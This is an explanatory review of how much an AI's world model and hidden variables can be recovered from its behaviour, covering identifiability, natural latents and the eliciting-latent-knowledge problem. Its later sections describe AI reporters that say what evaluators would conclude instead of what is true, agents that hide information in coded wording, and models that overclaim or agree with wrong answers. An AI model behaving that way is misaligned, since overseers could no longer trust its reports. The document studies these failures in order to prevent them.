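For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the possible error is about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. The method is less informative about rare events. If P is 0.01 and n is 51, the possible error is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent can be very capable without knowing how likely a rare accident is. We can learn nothing about the individual probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it is optimal. Its choices can show that one action is more likely to succeed than another, but not whether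 both are likely or both unlikely.

In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to random behaviour.

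### The price of recovering a world model

These theorems are compatible with the bounds because the two sets of results make different assumptions about what the observer sees. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from an AI's behaviour before anything changes. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer also knows what the AI would do under a huge range of changes. In the medical example, learning how the AI responds to different values of q, and to mixtures of the drug with other changes, would narrow the range (−0.4 to 0.8) to a single number. This does not violate the causal hierarchy theorem, since the new data come from interventions.

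Recovering a causal world model is useful because the observer can use it to predict good decisions for other goals and for more complicated changes, beyond the conduct already seen. An agent's behaviour under new goals reveals less about its world model than its behaviour in new environments does. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, because it would need only the probabilities of what follows each action. It would need to know the causal direction if someone intervened on one of the variables.

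Testing an AI under enough conditions may be impractical or dangerous, so observers will often have to describe a change and ask what the AI would do. They must then assume that the AI believes the description and would act the same way if the change were real. They also need grounds to think it would decide well in untested conditions. If its world model is wrong about those conditions, its decisions may be bad, and the theorems no longer guarantee that the recovered model matches the world.

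An observer who wants to learn the AI's beliefs rather than facts about the world can instead assume that the AI acts nearly optimally according to its own world model. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm then recovers that model, even if it is false. For example, a robot that wrongly thinks the door opens half the time would switch goals at around k = 50. The observer can no longer check the assumption by measuring the robot's success, because a robot with false beliefs may plan well and still fail. The method also works only if the robot pursues the goals it is given. If it secretly preferred to keep the door shut, it might choose the goal of fewer openings for every k, and the observer would conclude that it thought the door never opened.

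## Must two models that make the same predictions share the same hidden variables?

In the hospital example, the observer and the AI described patients with the same variables, such as blood pressure. But an AI may make predictions using its own hidden variables, which nobody records and people may have no words for. Two models can make the same predictions about everything we can measure and still have different hidden variables, even if each model has only two. So we can't count on being able to translate one model's beliefs into the other's terms.

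### Changing coordinates

Suppose a model predicts the air temperature in a greenhouse from the settings of a heater. It keeps track of the temperatures of the air and the floor, a and f, in degrees above the temperature outside. Each hour it updates them to

a′ = 0.5a + 0.3f + u
f′ = 0.2a + 0.7f

where u is the heat added, and it outputs a. If the greenhouse starts cold and the heater adds 1 degree for a single hour, the model predicts air temperatures of 1, 0.5 and 0.31 over the next three hours.

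A second model keeps track of the sum of the two temperatures, s = a + f, and their difference, d = a − f. Its updates are

s′ = 0.85s − 0.15d + u
d′ = −0.05s + 0.35d + u

and it outputs (s + d)/2. After the same burst of heat, s and d are 1 and 1, then 0.7 and 0.3, then 0.55 and 0.07, so this model also predicts 1, 0.5 and 0.31.

The agreement holds for every heater schedule. Engineers write a linear system as x′ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx, where x is the state, u the input and y the output. For any invertible matrix T, we can describe the same system with the state z = Tx:

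z′ = TAT⁻¹z + TBu
y = CT⁻¹z

The effect of a burst of input after k further steps is CAᵏB in the first description and CT⁻¹(TAT⁻¹)ᵏTB in the second. The T's cancel, so the two are equal.

An observer who sees only the heater settings and the air temperatures therefore can't tell how warm the model takes the floor to be. A third model could treat the floor as twice as warm and half as influential and make the same predictions. The observer can still identify some features of the model, such as its decay rates. In all three models, the state is a mixture of two components that shrink to 86 per cent and 34 per cent of their size each hour, because changing coordinates does not alter the eigenvalues of A. If the observer also asks the model to predict the readings of a floor thermometer, they can identify the predicted floor temperature too, although the model could still store the air and floor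 temperatures as their sum and difference.

### States that never reach the output

Now suppose the greenhouse warms a storeroom next door, but the storeroom has no effect on the greenhouse. A model might track the storeroom's temperature r with the rule r′ = 0.1a + 0.9r, with a different rule, or not at all. It would predict the same air temperatures in each case.

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán gave a test for such hidden states. We stack the rows C, CA, CA² and so on into a matrix, with one row for each state. If the matrix has full rank, the observer can work out the starting state from the inputs and outputs, and the system is *observable*. For the air and the floor, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.3), which are linearly independent. For just the air and the storeroom, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so the storeroom is unobservable. A thermometer in the storeroom would add the row (0,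 1) and make the storeroom observable. With an AI, a question about the storeroom could serve as the second thermometer, provided that the answer depends on the hidden state in a known way.

Kálmán's decomposition divides a system's state into four parts, according to whether the input can affect each part and whether the part affects the output. If the system starts from rest, only the part that the input can affect and that also affects the output contributes to the system's input-output behaviour, so the other three are superfluous. Two linear models with the same input-output behaviour and no superfluous states can differ only by a change of coordinates. But a model may also contain any number of superfluous states, and its inputs and outputs would not constrain what those states represented.

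### Known equations and unknown numbers

Scientists often know the form of a system's equations from physics or biology and need to find only the numbers in them. In *On Structural Identifiability* (1970), Richard Bellman and Karl Åström named the question of whether perfect data would determine these numbers. A later review, *Structural Identifiability of Compartmental Models* (2025), covers systems of compartments, such as organs or groups of people, with flows between them.

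For example, suppose doctors inject a drug into a patient's blood. The drug passes into other tissue at rate p and returns at rate q, while the body removes it from the blood at rate m and from the tissue at rate n. Measurements of the blood alone determine p + m, q + n and pq. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.06, both of the following explanations fit:

| | Into tissue (p) | Back to blood (q) | Removed from blood (m) | Removed from tissue (n) |
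|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Second explanation | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Since no rate can be negative, the identified set for n runs from 0 to 0.28. If the doctors know that the tissue cannot remove the drug, only the first explanation remains. Known equations therefore fix the coordinates, but they may still leave more unknowns than the measurements can determine. They can also leave a finite number of solutions. If a patient swallows the drug, an absorption rate of 1, a removal rate of 0.2 and a volume of 10 litres give the same blood measurements as an absorption rate of 0.2, a removal rate of 1 and a volume of 2 litres. Such parameters are identified locally but not globally.

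### Varying the input

These results assume that the experimenter tries informative inputs. If the greenhouse heater adds 1 degree an hour for a long time, the air settles at about 3.3 degrees above the outside temperature. A single-state model, a′ = 0.7a + u, predicts the same temperature. A short burst of heat would distinguish the two models, since the single-state model predicts 1, 0.7 and 0.49 degrees instead of 1, 0.5 and 0.31.

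Engineers call an input *persistently exciting* of order n if it varies enough to determine n coefficients of the response. Formally, take the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the long-run average of u(t − i)u(t − j). The matrix must be nonsingular. A constant input has order 1, a single sine wave has order 2, and random noise has every order. We can rewrite the greenhouse model without its hidden states as

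a(t) = 1.2a(t − 1) − 0.29a(t − 2) + u(t − 1) − 0.7u(t − 2)

This model has four coefficients, so an input of order 4, such as two sine waves of different frequencies, would identify them. A year of routine questions to an AI may, like the constant heater, vary too little to identify what produces its answers.

Even a varied input can fail to distinguish two models if it is too simple a function of the output. Suppose a thermostat always sets the input u to −0.2a, where a is the output. Then a′ = 0.7a + u and a′ = 0.9a + 2u both reduce to a′ = 0.5a, and no record can distinguish them unless someone occasionally overrides the thermostat.

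### Machines with finitely many states

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied similar problems for machines with a finite number of states. He found that even when every two states of a machine can be told apart by some experiment, there may be no single experiment that is certain to reveal which state the machine started in.

A program with three states shows how this can happen. In state 1, it answers yes to question A and no to question B. In state 2, it answers no to A and yes to B. In state 3, it answers no to both. After answering either question, it moves to state 1. One question is enough to distinguish any two of these states. But if we ask A first and get a no, the program might have started in state 2 or state 3, and we can't find out which by asking more questions, because it is now in state 1 either way. Likewise, if we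 ask B first and get a no, we can't find out whether it started in state 1 or state 3.

If we had two copies of the program in the same unknown state, we could ask A of one and B of the other, and the two answers would identify the state. Developers can do this with an AI model because they can save it mid-conversation and continue from that point as often as they like. The method doesn't work on a human witness, who will remember the first question when answering the second.

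Copies don't remove every ambiguity. Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments, there is another machine that would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. For example, a program could give the same answers as ours for 1,000 questions and then answer no to everything. It would need many more states to keep count, so an observer who knows that the program has too few states to count that high can rule this explanation out.

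Software testers rely on such bounds. The W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed, produces a finite list of tests from a specification. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that any program that passes all of them and has no more states than the specification behaves identically to it on every input. Some learning algorithms use these tests to check a machine they have inferred from a program's outputs. But *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) notes that without some restriction on the machines considered, no finite list of tests can give this guarantee in general.

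Allowing the program extra states greatly increases the number of tests needed. For a specification with s states and i possible inputs, the number of tests grows in proportion to s²iᵉ⁺¹, where e is the number of extra states, according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022). With 10 states and 2 inputs, that expression is 200 for no extra states, about 205,000 for 10 and about 210 million for 20. For a language model that can receive 50,000 different words, each extra state would multiply the number of tests by about 50,000. The maximum number of extra states is also hard to estimate in practice, as *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) points out.

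Even a complete set of tests shows only how the program behaves. We could rename its states, or split one state into two that behave identically, and the program would still pass every test.

### Rotating hidden factors

Statisticians found the same freedom when they tried to explain test scores with hidden abilities. In factor analysis, each score is a weighted sum of a few uncorrelated factors plus independent noise. The table gives two sets of weights for four school tests.

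| Test | Numerical ability | Verbal ability | General ability | Preference for numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Algebra | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Vocabulary | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

The first two columns describe pupils by their numerical and verbal ability, and the last two by their general ability and how much they favour numbers over words. Both pairs of factors give a covariance of 0.64 between arithmetic and algebra, and of zero between arithmetic and vocabulary. Rotating the first pair by 45 degrees produces the second, and rotating it by any other angle would produce factors that fit the scores equally well. If the factors follow a normal distribution, the scores contain no further information that could help us choose between them.

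Rotation becomes detectable if the factors are fully independent and at most one of them is normally distributed, because rotating such factors usually makes them dependent on each other. *Independent component analysis* relies on this, but it assumes that the factors combine linearly, and neural networks may combine them nonlinearly. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, showed that without this assumption, many different sets of independent hidden variables can always be found. For example, we could describe each day at a café by how its temperature ranks among all days, and how its sales rank among days with the same temperature. These two ranks are independent, and together they determine the temperature and the sales. Ranking by sales first would give a different pair that works equally well.

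Additional data can rule out one of the two descriptions. Suppose numerical ability has twice the variance among pupils at a second school, while verbal ability has the same variance as before. General ability and the preference for numbers would then have a covariance of 0.5 at this school. An observer can therefore reject the second description, assuming that the true factors are uncorrelated at both schools and that the abilities affect test scores in the same way at both. For nonlinear models, Hyvärinen and colleagues later proved that a recorded variable such as time or location can serve the same purpose as the school, if it changes the distributions of the hidden variables in enough different ways. The observer can then separate the hidden variables from one another, but cannot determine their order or scales, and each scale may be stretched unevenly.

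An intervention can also help identify the factors. If a tutor improves only numerical ability, the arithmetic and algebra scores will rise together and the other two will stay the same, which reveals one of the factors directly. But this inference relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that tutoring affects only numerical ability. The scores would change in exactly the same way if tutoring raised general ability and the preference for numbers by equal amounts.

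### Natural latents

All these remedies require someone to choose the right data or restrict the model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask whether some hidden variables are translatable whatever variables the other party happens to use. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ can satisfy two conditions:

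- *mediation*: once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common;
- *redundancy*: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂ and that each of their latents satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

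Suppose a delivery company has two depots. On one day in ten, its drivers strike and neither depot makes any deliveries. On other days, each depot independently makes between 1 and 6 deliveries. Alice's latent is whether there is a strike. It satisfies redundancy because she can infer it from either depot's total, and mediation because the totals are independent once she knows it.

Bob may have no concept of a strike, but he needs some latent that makes the depots independent given its value. Let q be the probability of a strike given a particular value of his latent. Each depot then makes no deliveries with probability q, so by independence, exactly one of them makes no deliveries with probability 2q(1 − q). Alice and Bob agree that this never happens, so q must be 0 or 1. Bob's latent therefore determines whether there is a strike, which means Alice's latent is a function of his.

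The converse also holds. Bob could use either depot's total as his latent, since the depots are trivially independent once he knows one total. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use, it must be a function of each total alone, which is the redundancy condition. Bob's latent may contain more than Alice's, such as the exact number of deliveries, so she may not be able to translate all of his beliefs. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

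The guarantee fails for two weather stations that each report rain half the time and disagree on 10 per cent of days. Alice's latent variable is the actual weather, which she thinks each station independently gets wrong about 5.3 per cent of the time. Bob's is the first station's report, which he thinks the second station matches 90 per cent of the time. Alice and Bob assign the same probability as each other to every pair of reports. But when only the first station reports rain, Alice thinks there is an even chance of rain, while Bob's latent has the value "rain". Bob's latent does not determine Alice's, because she cannot be certain of the weather from one station's report.

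### How demanding are the conditions?

Exact natural latents are rare. Two people who see the same random bit share one, but *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* shows that this latent disappears if noise replaces one person's copy 1 per cent of the time. The copies still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, out of a possible 1, but both people can no longer calculate any informative variable with certainty. The depot example also depended on a probability of exactly zero. For two variables with a joint normal distribution, such as the temperatures in two nearby towns, an informative exact natural latent exists only if they are perfectly correlated.

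Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow for errors. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one observable, and the mediation error is the information the observables still share once the latent is known. If Alice's latent has a redundancy error of at most r bits and Bob's has a mediation error of m bits, then Bob's latent leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

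In their example, a coin's probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Alice's latent is whether most of the first batch were heads, and Bob's is the coin's bias. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, almost all of it from coins that are nearly fair. The two batches are independent given the coin's bias, so knowing Bob's latent leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

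Translating the exact bias is harder. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* measures how much a second batch of data would add to what the first reveals about a latent. A second batch of the same size halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are. So Alice and Bob can easily agree on whether a coin favours heads, but not on its bias to unlimited precision.

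The same article shows that, for normally distributed observables with correlation ρ, a latent that explains the whole correlation leaves a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for at least one of the two observables. This minimum approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1, but is zero when the observables are identical. At a correlation of 0.99, the observables share about 2.8 bits, so an error of half a bit still leaves a useful common concept. Leaving some of the correlation unexplained reduces the redundancy error, but for strongly correlated observables the larger of the two errors can't fall much below a fifth of a bit.

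Alice and Bob must also agree closely about the observables. In an example from *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a cable carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, yet Alice's natural latent contains the whole message while Bob's is empty. In practice, a single transmission would bring them into agreement, because it provides about a million bits of evidence. The example is more worrying for an unused cable, or for an AI's predictions about conditions it has never encountered.

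A latent may also contain irrelevant noise. Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* proves that whenever a noisy latent approximately satisfies the conditions, some exact function of the observables does too, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Later work reduced this factor to 96 and showed that it cannot be below 1.948. With a factor of 96, a noisy latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a noise-free one with an error of at most 0.096 bits, which is small enough to be useful. If the noisy latent's error is 0.1 bits, the bound rises to 9.6 bits, which guarantees almost nothing.

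### Translating several concepts at once

Most models use many latent variables, each relevant to a different part of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, which *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural* compares with natural latents, allows for this by labeling each latent variable with the set of observables it helps to explain. A model gets a perfect score if, for every set of observables, the latents that contribute to any of them contain no more information than the observables.

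Suppose points on a map fall into four clusters, which form two groups. One model could generate each point from all the previous ones, while another could have separate variables for the location of each group and each cluster. The second model scores much better on small sets of points, because a single point gives a good estimate of where its cluster is. If two models both score perfectly, each concept in one, together with the broader concepts above it, determines the corresponding concepts in the other. Natural latents are the special case with a single shared variable. Real models will seldom score perfectly, and Eisenstat's result for imperfect scores allows some information to leak between neighbouring concepts.

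### Applying the theorem to an AI

To apply these results to an AI, we would take Alice's position and give the AI Bob's. We can check whether our own concept satisfies redundancy, and we can compare the AI's predictions with ours. But we can't tell from its predictions whether its hidden variables satisfy mediation. The AI might have a variable that explains only part of what two observables have in common, and account for the rest in some other way. The theorem would then not guarantee that the variable contains our concept.

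Wentworth and Lorell give some reasons to expect concepts to match in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they already divided the world much as adults do, and researchers have found similar internal representations in neural networks trained separately. The evidence from networks is weaker than it may seem, since most of them learn from text and pictures that humans produced. They might share our concepts because of that training, and might form different ones if trained on other kinds of data.

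The concepts people care about most may be the hardest to translate. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that human values concern latent variables in our own models of the world. For example, a nurse wants a patient to be free of pain, not just to report a low number on a pain scale. What the patient says or how they move may not fully reveal their pain, so pain may fail the redundancy condition even if the nurse and an AI predict the patient's words and movements equally well. Where the condition holds, the theorem shows that a translation exists, but someone still has to find it.

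## Can correct feedback train a model to report what it believes?

If people can't work out how an AI's hidden variables translate into human language, they might train the AI to translate them by asking it questions and rewarding correct answers. They would hope that it learned to say what it believes. But they can reward only the answers they can check, and on those questions, an AI that says what it believes gives the same answers as one that says what its evaluator would conclude.

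### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical AI that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond, which the owner can see only through a camera. Part of the AI is a *predictor*, a network that predicts what the camera will show after a proposed series of actions. The AI then carries out actions that it predicts will produce footage the owner would like. Some of these plans are too complicated for the owner to follow, and some produce good footage only because they put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow take the picture into account.

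The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. This training could produce an honest reporter, which reports what the predictor believes happened, or an evaluation simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

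| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter: is the diamond there? | Evaluation simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief covers the lens with a torn picture | Obvious fake | No | No |
| A thief covers the lens with a perfect picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

An evaluator can judge the first three cases, and both reporters answer them correctly. The two would remain observationally equivalent however many similar cases were added. The fourth case separates them, but the evaluator would label it "yes", so training on it would penalise the honest reporter.

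Christiano and colleagues rely on clear cases of a predictor knowing something, without defining knowledge. In these cases, some feature of the network's computation reliably tracks the theft and improves the network's predictions. This is close to treating belief as an internal state that tracks the truth and guides action.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically using *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and utility. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when making it. In the vault example, arrows would run from the diamond to the camera, and from the camera to both the AI's answer and the evaluator's verdict. The answer and the verdict together determine the reward. No arrow runs directly from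 the diamond to the reward, because the developers can't see the diamond.

One diagram describes the real environment and another describes the agent's world model. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's actual value. It is *honest* if, given what the agent observes, o, no other value is more probable in the agent's own world model:

Pr(Y = answer | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y | o) for every value y

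A football referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time will sometimes relay a wrong call, which is honest but not truthful.

Under Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 4.1, honest and truthful answers coincide when the agent is capable enough and observes enough to settle the question. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's result that an agent that decides well under enough changes to its environment must have a nearly accurate causal model. For example, if the evidence settles that the diamond is gone, a perfect model gives this a probability of 1, so an agent whose probability is off by less than 0.5 will still have the truth as its best guess.

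Friedl and colleagues describe the first condition as being in a position to guess correctly, but they prove that this requires evidence that leaves no doubt. The referee's linesmen would therefore not meet the condition.

Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even without this condition. An agent that gives the diamond a 0.7 probability of being safe expects a reward of 0.7 for saying "safe" and 0.3 for saying "gone", so it does best by reporting its best guess. An evaluator who always knew the truth would therefore encourage honesty even in an agent that was often wrong.

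### Evaluators who make predictable mistakes

Real evaluators make mistakes. Suppose a picture over the lens fools the evaluator in 20 of 1,000 training cases, and the AI can recognise these cases. An honest agent's answers will match 980 of the labels, while an evaluation simulator's will match all 1,000. Theorem 5.1 generalises this result, showing that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the maximum reward is dishonest.

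An evaluator's mistake is learnable if the agent can tell that the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. If the evaluator mislabels 2 per cent of cases at random, the truth is still the best prediction of every label, so honesty still gets the most reward. Even an evaluator who misses 40 per cent of lens tricks makes no learnable mistake if the agent can't tell which ones the evaluator will miss.

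Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, created a similar incentive in experiments. A model could earn b by declaring a program correct, which an automatic checker couldn't verify, or r by finding an input that exposed a bug, which it could verify. If the model finds a bug with probability p, searching earns pr on average and bluffing earns b. When b is a fifth of r, searching earns more if the model succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. In their experiments, honesty never collapsed when pr was greater than b at the start. Some runs that started slightly below this threshold also stayed honest, because training improved the model's bug-finding quickly enough. But raising r too far caused the opposite problem. When pr was three times b, both code models they tested called about half of the correct programs buggy.

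The theorem covers agents that maximise reward perfectly, but a real network may not learn every mistake in its labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some of the errors in those labels and copied others.

### When the feedback is perfect

Theorem 5.2 removes the mistakes from training and still finds no guarantee of honesty. It has four premises:

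- the reward depends on whether the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess;
- that guess is always right during training;
- it is wrong in some conditions outside training;
- the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, so it might produce any of them.

From these premises, Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an evaluation simulator. The goals "say what is most probably true" and "say what the evaluator will conclude" have the same optimal policies in training but different ones elsewhere. An agent that learned the second goal would be an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

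Indifference means only that, for all the developers know, training might produce either an honest or a dishonest agent. A method that produced honest agents 99 times out of 100 would satisfy this premise, so the theorem doesn't show that training will produce a dishonest agent, or even that this is likely.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The proof establishes this only with the fourth premise. A training algorithm that rewards only behaviour may still favour one of two equally rewarded networks, because of where it starts or what it learns first. If we grant that the algorithm is indifferent between such networks, we need only show that an evaluation simulator performs optimally in training, as it does in the first three rows of the vault table.

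Some evidence suggests that selecting a model for performance does not determine whether it is honest. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on scientific tasks, found overclaiming in between 6.4 and 68.2 per cent of assessments, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 were only 0.16 points apart in overall quality, but they overclaimed in 9.7 and 32.6 per cent of assessments respectively. These figures do not measure honesty in Friedl and colleagues' sense, since a model that sincerely overrates its work can also overclaim.

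A solution has to reject at least one premise. Rejecting the first would require labels from a source other than the evaluator's best guess. Rejecting the third would require an evaluator who is right in all conditions. Rejecting the fourth would require a reason to expect training to favour honest reporters over simulators that earn the same reward.

### Looking for a tie-breaker

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for training strategies that would produce an honest reporter. *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among the 197 entries. The judges tested each strategy by trying to imagine an AI, even an unlikely one, that would defeat it, because they wanted a method that would work however the predictor worked internally.

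One idea in the original report was to penalise complexity. A simulator needs a model of how people reason, while an honest reporter needs only a kind of dictionary linking the predictor's concepts to ours. But the dictionary's size depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, the definition of "diamond" might be longer than a model of how people reason, and the penalty would then favour the simulator. Attempts to infer human goals by preferring simpler explanations ran into a similar problem.

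A penalty on computing time seems more promising. A simulator must work out everything a person would infer from the footage to answer even one question, whereas an honest reporter can reuse results the predictor has already computed. But if the training questions are easy, the simulation takes a fixed amount of time, and the honest reporter could take longer to search a predictor with ten trillion variables. Christiano and colleagues left open whether harder training questions could make the honest reporter reliably faster.

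Developers could also penalise reporters for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes whether a theft has occurred before it computes the footage, so an honest reporter can use earlier variables than a simulator can. But suppose a robber rigs the camera to show the diamond for ever, and only later decides whether to steal it. A reporter can then determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can determine whether the diamond will be safe. If a reporter answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is, it will use fewer late variables than an honest reporter, but it will still answer "safe" if the robber takes the diamond.

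Other entrants wanted to reward answers that vary with the predictor's state. Suppose 100 predicted nights look identical on camera, and the diamond is missing on 10 of them. A simulator gives the same answer for all 100, while an honest reporter answers "gone" for those 10. But a reporter can also use the predictor's state as a random seed. If a person watching the footage would give theft a 10 per cent chance, the reporter can use an arbitrary digit in the state to pick 10 nights and answer "gone" for those. Its answers vary as much as the honest reporter's, but on average only one of its 10 "gone" answers is correct.

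To rule out random answers, many entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers helped a second AI with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's state. A dishonest reporter could still pass on the helpful information in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions nobody can check, such as questions about events on the far side of the Moon. Restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers would make such codes harder to use. The judges gave prizes to entries with safeguards like these because defeating them required more pessimistic assumptions about the AI.

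Developers could also test for continuity by penalising answers that switch suddenly between similar internal states. Imagine a series of thefts in which a screen goes up in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. An honest reporter's answer would hardly change across the series, but a simulator's would switch suddenly from "gone" to "safe". The test would fail for a predictor that stores facts as sentences, because inserting the word "not" changes the state only slightly but reverses its meaning.

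Finally, training could start with a predictor so simple that translating its state is easier than simulating a person, and then make the predictor and reporter more complex together. Many machine learning researchers expect something similar to happen anyway, because a system that is honest early on may need only small updates to stay honest. This could fail if the predictor develops an entirely new way of making predictions. Extending the honest reporter to cover the new method might be harder than adding a simulation of a person, and the reporter could end up honest about only some of what the predictor knows.

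These counterexamples show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work, but not how often each would fail in practice. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

### Answers that are true under some interpretation

Even a reporter that reads the predictor's state accurately may misinterpret it. Suppose the predictor has a million internal on-or-off signals, and the reporter must choose one to translate as "the diamond is safe". If the signals behaved like independent coin tosses, about 1,000 of them would match the correct answers to ten questions by chance, but only about one would match the answers to twenty. More labelled cases therefore remove accidental matches, but not the signal for "the camera shows a diamond", which matches the correct answer whenever the camera is reliable.

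A reporter could also choose an interpretation to fit its answers. It could work out what the evaluator would say, find some combination of the predictor's signals whose value matches that answer, and treat that combination as the meaning of "the diamond is safe". Every answer would be true under this interpretation, but we couldn't learn from them what the predictor believed. Requiring the reporter's answers to be true of the predictor's state achieves little unless something else determines which states correspond to which words.

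Rewarding the truth about the vault could also train the reporter to correct the predictor's mistakes instead of reporting its beliefs. If the predictor mistakenly represents a stolen diamond as safe, a better-informed reporter would get more reward for saying "gone". The owner would be glad to know this, but it isn't what the predictor believes.

### Labels that an ordinary evaluator could not produce

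Developers can stage some cases so that the theorem's first premise doesn't hold for them. In one of Christiano and colleagues' proposals, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the case. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator might exploit number 9, while an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observer will get the answer wrong.

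*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses the same principle to train a language model to have an honest alternate personality. The model that generates the training data has both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions in its context, along with information about which set produced each response. A reviewer who saw only the response would lack this information, so simulating such a reviewer is no longer the easiest way to fit the data.

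Staged cases work like an instrumental variable, because they change what happened without changing what an ordinary observer would conclude. But they can't rule out a simulator that reasons as well as the operator and checks all 100 weaknesses. Such a simulator would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understood. AI assistants could help the operator learn more physics, which would rule out more simulators. Christiano and colleagues worry that training may give a predictor knowledge far more easily than any process of explanation could give it to people. Even so, a simulator that fails only when a trick would fool well-informed experts is much less dangerous than one that any hidden screen can fool.

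Another proposal is to train a model on the verdicts of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model might instead learn to simulate an evaluator only slightly better than the best one in training. Harris and colleagues ran a small test of a related method, in which each prompt describes the evaluator. Their model judged users' answers to one-digit sums. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 depending on how suggestible the evaluator was.

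If all these values of s were equally likely, a model that didn't know s would earn the same average reward for correcting wrong answers as for agreeing with them. Telling the model about the evaluator makes the rewards differ, because correcting the user earns more reward when s is below 1. When the researchers described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a kind the model had never encountered in training, the rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 48 per cent to 22 per cent, although three of the nine runs did not improve.

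This was a fairly easy test, since training had already rewarded corrections whenever s was below 1. A strict evaluator can also check a one-digit sum, so a model that simulated such an evaluator would score as well as a model that reported its own belief.

### How honesty generalises in practice

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether training on easy questions carries over to harder ones, and also tested methods that use no correct answers. Both kinds of method often picked up features that were more prominent than truth. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods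 sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct answers.

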